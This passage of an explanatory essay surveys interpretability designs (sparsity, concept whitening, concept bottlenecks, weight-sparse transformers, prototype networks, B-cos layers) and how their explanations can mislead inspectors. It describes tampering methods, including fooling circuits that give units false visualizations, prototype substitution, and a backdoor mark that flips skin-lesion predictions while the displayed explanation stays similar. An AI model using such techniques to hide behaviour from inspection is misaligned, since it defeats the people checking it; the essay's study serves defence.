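Three units with inputs of 4, 1 and 0 output about 3.75, 0.05 and 0, so the largest value hardly changes and the 1 almost disappears. If all three inputs are 2, each shrinks to 0.67. A network therefore loses less of a concept by representing it with one unit than by spreading it over three. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

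That is an average improvement, and some of the meaning could remain in activations too weak to appear in any unit's visualization or top examples. If the next step rescales the layer's output, as is common in language models, it could multiply the three values of 0.67 by 3 and recover the original 2, 2 and 2.

Concept whitening goes further by assigning concepts to particular units. It transforms a layer's activations so that no two units are correlated, then rotates them so that photographs of a chosen concept, such as beds, strongly activate a chosen unit. But uncorrelated units can still share information. Suppose one unit's value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another's is −2 when the first is 0, and 1 otherwise. Their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second. Units without an assigned concept remain as hard to interpret as before.

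A concept bottleneck model trains every unit in one layer on a labelled concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and classifies images using only those units. An inspector can check the whole layer without relying on visualizations by testing each unit on new labelled photographs. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) expect hidden manipulation to be easier to discover in such a model than in networks whose explanations are example images. The main drawback is the need for labels, although other researchers have generated lists of concepts automatically.

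Labels establish what a unit does on photographs, but they don't determine what image a visualization search will find. Inception V1's last-layer units also have labels, and the fooling circuits gave every one of them a false visualization. A concept unit's output can also carry information beyond its label. If the wing unit outputs 0.9 for sparrows and 0.8 for gulls, the next layer can use the difference to tell them apart, even though the unit correctly detects wings in both. The units in layers before the bottleneck have no labels.

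### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network has little room to spread one concept over many units.

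They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

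Some of the circuits were clear enough for the team to predict a model's mistakes. One model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The team reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and it did. The channel that holds the average records depth in the strength of its activation, so a visualization that maximizes it, whether image or text, would show only the deepest nesting and miss the shallower levels.

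An inspector can verify weight sparsity for every unit by counting its connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls it a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse. But a unit with few connections can still have more than one meaning. When Gao and colleagues checked the parts of the quotation-mark circuit on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

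Sparsity wouldn't rule out a misleading unit either. The six units of the fooling circuit have only six connections among them, and A, B and C each take input from two units. But sparsity would make such a circuit easier to find, because an inspector who traced A's connections would quickly reach E.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models give a better trade-off between ability and clarity, but the team has not managed to keep this clarity beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

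Small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with different tasks and mostly found smaller circuits too. But one unit responded negatively to female names in the reduced circuit and positively to male names in the full model. The method even found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Studying units only inside the reduced circuit can therefore produce a clear description that is false of the full model.

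Drori blames the method for extracting circuits, not sparse training itself. These experiments also set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful results.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by studying the full models, one weight at a time. They switched off a weight and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where it applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight only where it didn't apply undid at most 25%.

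| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to pass the strictest test, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed it. Some may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, because the rules were mostly based on nearby words and couldn't use their meaning. The results support a large average improvement, but an inspector still can't assume that any given weight will be understandable.

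A correct label for a unit can also leave out a lot. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model detects numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguished one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. The label "detects numbers" is correct, but it omits that the network treats these cases separately before combining them.

### Units tied to training images

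Prototype networks take each unit's picture from the training data. Each prototype unit stores a vector and measures how similar that vector is to the network's internal representation of each part of an image. In many of these networks, a projection step during training replaces each stored vector with the representation of the closest patch from a training photograph. That patch can then serve as the unit's picture. The last layer classifies an image by weighing its similarities to all the prototypes.

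This comes with a modest guarantee. In ProtoViT, a recent version, similarity is a sum of up to four cosines, so it can't exceed 4. The unit's own patch scores exactly 4 if it appears in the same context, so the picture is an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible, found without a search. The guarantee doesn't extend to other patches that activate the unit strongly, because two patches can have similar internal representations and look nothing alike to a person.

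Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated this with networks that classify bird species. They replaced every prototype with the closest match from another set of photographs, either of cars or of 13 bird species that the networks had never learned, and then briefly retrained the networks. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Network inside ProtoViT | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
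| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one of the altered networks, a unit whose picture was a car headlight gave a bird's eye a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4, so the unit is misleading by the definition used for feature visualizations. An inspector would notice pictures of cars at once, but pictures of unfamiliar birds are more worrying because they look like reasonable prototypes for a bird classifier. Baniecki and Biecek argue that people readily see a resemblance between a patch and a prototype when they expect one, even if the network matched the two for another reason.

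The experiment doesn't prove that the original prototypes were false. The substitution changed the units slightly, and the retraining partly made up for that change. An inspector can also detect the substitution by finding the patches in bird photographs that activate each prototype most. The same check against natural images exposes a fooled feature visualization, so it is still needed even when a prototype is linked directly to a training photograph.

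PIP-Net, another prototype network, doesn't use the projection step, so this substitution doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek instead trained skin-lesion classifiers of this type to change their prediction when a small mark appears in a corner of the image. They also trained the networks to represent the marked image similarly to the original, so that the displayed explanation would stay much the same. In the most successful attack, the mark changed 91.0% of the predictions, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The last layer receives only the prototype units' activations, so some difference in them must have carried the information about the mark, but that difference didn't stand out in the displayed explanation.

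Two papers from 2026 try to improve prototype networks by making the prototypes' pictures more different from one another. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to collapse onto the same part of an image because training for correct classification outweighs mild penalties for similarity, and it proposes a strict geometric constraint instead. Lin (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, pairs each prototype with its own attention component and reaches 81.69% accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs. More varied pictures could reveal more of what the network uses, but they can be just as false as repetitive ones.

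*Beyond L₂* (2026) comes closer to a formal guarantee. It extends abductive explanations to a wide range of prototype networks. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that is enough to guarantee the model's prediction. Here the facts concern the network's internal representation, so an explanation could prove that an image's similarities to certain prototypes force the answer "sparrow", but not that a person would see those similarities in the pictures.

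### From one layer to a deep network

In a network with a single layer of B-cos or bilinear units, every unit's visualization determines its behaviour. But such a network can recognize only simple patterns, and none of these proposals extends the guarantee to every unit of a deep network that classifies photographs well.

Even then, the guarantee would hold only for a viewer who calculates the unit's responses using the formula and how common each pattern is. In the example with B = 2, the unit's weights still look like a checkerboard but it still responds twice as strongly to a typical edge, so someone who just looks at the picture will get it wrong.

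Verifiable structure can still make tampering harder. If a developer states that a network contains only B-cos layers, an inspector who finds the fooling circuit's ReLUs will know that the statement is false. A tamperer would then have to build the switch between photographs and synthetic images from B-cos layers. It is unclear how difficult that would be. Lemma 2 requires only that the network be flexible enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. A deep B-cos network probably is, since it can classify photographs about as well as an ordinary network.

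To test whether a proposed structure helps, researchers could train two networks on the same data, one with the structure and one without, and try to fool the visualizations of both. They could also have people use only the visualizations to predict each unit's response to photographs from its whole activation range. Geirhos and colleagues end the call for more structure on their conference poster with "More work needed!", and this comparison would be a good place to start. The results should cover the worst units as well as the average, because an inspector who relies on the structure instead of checking each unit has no other protection against them.
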